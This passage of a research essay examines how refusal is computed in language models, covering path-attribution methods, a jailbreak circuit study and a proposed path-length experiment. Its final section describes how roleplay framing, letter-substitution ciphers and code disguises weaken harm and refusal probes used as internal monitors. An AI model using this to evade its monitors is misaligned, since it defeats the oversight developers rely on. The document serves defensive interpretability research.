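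Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, search for a small set of layers that is enough for a model to recall a fact. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they look for layers that can process the name well enough for the model to answer "German". At the layers in between, they substitute values from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name in place of Merkel's. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers but not all, and usually a second, longer set also worked.

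An experimenter could do the same with "bomb" and "table". This would show how many layers have to process the harmful word, but not how many modules the signal passes through after it leaves the word's position. If refusal resembles factual recall, it may have several routes of different lengths, each sufficient to produce it.

### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide a network's output among all its paths. The method moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real input. At each step it multiplies the gradients along a path, then adds up the results:

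$$C_p=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{\partial A^0}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

$A^l$ is the activation of the path's neuron in layer $l$, $A^L$ is the output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. By the chain rule, the gradients of all paths add up to the total gradient at every step. The paths' contributions therefore add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, and the contributions of the paths through any one neuron add up to that neuron's contribution. Earlier researchers used the same definition to trace grammar in language models, but they did not account for contributions at every level in this way and had no efficient search for the strongest paths.

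One of the paper's examples is a small network that computes $d=a+b-ab$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ each affect $d$ both directly and through a neuron $c$ that multiplies them. At $a=-1$ and $b=2$, the output is 3. The table compares the contributions calculated by two forms of path patching, using zero as the baseline.

| Path | Contribution | Effect of patching only this path | Effect when all other paths are patched |
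|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ directly to $d$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a$ through $c$ to $d$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ through $c$ to $d$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ directly to $d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The two routes from $a$ cancel, so a method that scored only whole neurons would give $a$ no importance. Patching detects both routes but counts the product twice or not at all, and only the contributions add up to the output. A module could likewise appear irrelevant to refusal if one of its paths promoted refusal and another promoted compliance. In a digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3", because strong paths through it canceled.

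The algorithm searches for the strongest paths by building them one neuron at a time. For each partial path, it calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any path that begins that way, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path contributes more than every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can contribute more. On a laptop, the search took 11 minutes to find the top 100,000 of about $1.5\times10^{28}$ paths in a 12-layer digit classifier. Language models are much harder to search, since the neuron-level gradients between just one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

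The experiment closest to a language model used a 12-layer vision transformer. The researchers took two layers at a time and sorted paths by whether they passed through an attention head or skipped the attention module in each layer. For layers 1 and 10, paths that skipped attention in both carried nearly all of the output. For layers 1 and 5, the largest share came from paths that skipped attention in layer 1 and passed through a head in layer 5. Paths through heads in both layers 1 and 5 had a small net effect because their positive and negative contributions nearly canceled.

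This does not show that the vision transformer relies on short paths, because a path that skips attention in two layers can still pass through 22 of the 24 modules. The paper's other demonstrations use digit classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so the paper provides no evidence about refusal.

Path contributions can also add up exactly to the output while a short path's contribution depends on a longer computation. In the earlier two-module network, the first module copies its input and the second is a neuron with a threshold. Moving the input from 0 to 1 gives contributions of 1 for the path that skips both modules, 1 for the first module alone, 0.5 for the second alone, and 0.5 for the path through both. These add up to the correct output of 3. But the second module would output 0 without the first, so the 0.5 assigned to the second module alone still depends on the computation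 through both.

### Jet expansions and discovered circuits

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also rewrites a residual network as a sum over paths. It approximates each module with a truncated Taylor series, which describes a function near a point by its value and derivatives there. This gives a term for each path, plus a remainder that may not shrink as the series gets longer. Researchers can expand the same network in different ways, so a path's share depends partly on the expansion they choose. The advantage is that they can examine some paths without any prompts.

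Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its safety-trained chat version. They examined paths with no attention and at most one MLP, which depend only on the current token, and added up the probability these paths gave to toxic word pairs. The total fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377, although a standard toxicity score fell from 21.25 to zero. Safety training thus seems to have left these very short paths almost unchanged. This does not show that refusal takes long paths, because refusal needs at least one attention module and these paths have none.

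In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that makes Llama-2-7B-Chat comply when an optimized suffix is added to the prompt. They represented the model as about 1.6 million connections between components and learned which 5% best reproduced the compliant opening. They then removed these connections for the first token of the reply and let the intact model write the rest. The model refused up to 80% of the attacks, compared with 30% when they inserted a random first token instead.

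The circuit helps produce "Sure", but it may not be specific to jailbreaks. With the circuit removed, the model almost always began the same way, and it wrote nonsense if the connections stayed off for the whole reply. Mehrbod and colleagues did not test ordinary tasks. A detector would also need a low rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. The list of connections does not give a path length either, because roughly 80,000 connections can form a vast number of short and long paths.

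### A direct test of path length

Path patching could measure refusal's path lengths if the experimenter grouped paths by length instead of testing them one by one. Take a harmful prompt and a harmless one that have the same number of tokens and differ in a word or two. Let $s_m^{(k)}$ be the residual stream after $m$ modules when paths of up to $k$ modules carry the harmful prompt and longer paths carry the harmless one. Then

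$$s_m^{(k)}=s_{m-1}^{(k)}+M_m\big(s_{m-1}^{(k-1)}\big)$$

Passing through module $M_m$ adds one to a path's length, so the module receives the stream in which only paths of up to $k-1$ modules carry the harmful prompt. For $k\ge 0$, the calculation starts from the harmful prompt's embedding, and $k=-1$ is an ordinary run on the harmless prompt.

For a 64-module model, computing every value of $k$ takes 2,144 module evaluations, about as much work as 34 ordinary runs. The method recomputes everything, including attention patterns, so a chain that works by redirecting a head's attention counts at its full length. As a check, the refusal score at $k=0$ must equal that of the harmless prompt, because the last position holds the same formatting token in both prompts.

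The score should compare the probability of several complete refusals with that of several helpful answers, since the first token mostly reflects wording. If $R_k$ is this score when paths of up to $k$ modules carry the harmful prompt, the share of the effect they produce is

$$F_k=\frac{R_k-R_{-1}}{R_n-R_{-1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of modules. Exchanging the two prompts shows what the paths longer than $k$ can do alone. Both measurements are necessary. In the threshold network, with inputs of 0 and 1, paths of up to one module produce 2 of the 3 units and the longest path alone produces none. The remaining unit needs both.

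The prompts should include blatant requests, requests whose harm depends on context, and harmless requests with alarming words. Pairs in which one word changes a factual answer would serve as a baseline, because even ordinary reading uses some modules. The experimenter would then repeat the test on the base model, and also with the same attack text added to both prompts in each pair. Base models refuse less often, so the comparison with the base model should use raw scores rather than shares.

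| Measurement | Short-path account | Long-path account | Parallel routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths carry the harmful prompt | Refusal appears after a few modules | Refusal appears only at large $k$ | Early for blatant requests, later for others |
| Only longer paths carry it | Refusal soon disappears as $k$ rises | Refusal persists until $k$ is large | Short and long paths can each suffice for some requests |
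| Change from base to safety-trained model | Mostly at short lengths | Mostly at long lengths | At both |
| Successful attack | Weakens short contributions to refusal | Weakens long ones, while short paths still favor compliance | Weakens every route that would suffice |

Mixed inputs may disrupt later modules, so the experimenter would have to let the model write full replies and discard incoherent ones. A long path might not involve complex reasoning, because a module that only amplifies a signal still adds one to the path's length.

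Two other measurements would help interpret the result. One is the sum of the contributions from Complete Path Contribution at each path length, which a similar recursion can compute without searching for individual paths. The other is the connected components that Kim and Lim measured, which would show whether part of the refusal arises only when neighboring layers act together.

### Where internal monitors fail

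Developers can also use internal signals to catch attacks. A monitor might use one probe to detect recognition of harm, usually at the request, and another to detect the refusal signal just before the reply. These probes can fail under different attacks because the signals come from different parts of the route.

Roleplay is mainly a problem for the refusal probe. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that placing a request in a fictional setting weakens internal signals more at the start of the reply than at the request. Restoring the missing signal at the start of the reply raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for one kind of roleplay but by only 0.2 for another. A harm probe at the request may therefore still work when a refusal probe does not, but the point of failure varies between attacks.

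A cipher can defeat the harm probe as well. Frank taught three models a letter-substitution code in the prompt and sent them encoded requests. In Phi-4-mini, the detection signal fell from 37.1 to 4.3 at layer 16, and encoded requests resembled harmless ones at the gate's layer. The signal rose above the harmless level only at layers 24 to 29, too late for the gate to use it. A probe at those later layers might catch the request, though the rise could also reflect decoding. Frank advises against relying on a single early representation.

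The two probes also raise different false alarms. A refusal probe may react when a model declines because it lacks knowledge, and a harm probe may react to a legitimate question about a dangerous subject. When a model is about to answer a request it recognizes as harmful, the harm signal should be strong and the refusal signal weak, so a monitor could flag that combination for a closer check. It would miss Chua and colleagues' code-disguised requests, which suppressed both signals until the model began to write. To catch these, the monitor would also have to keep checking both signals during the reply, when the model may already have written some harmful text.
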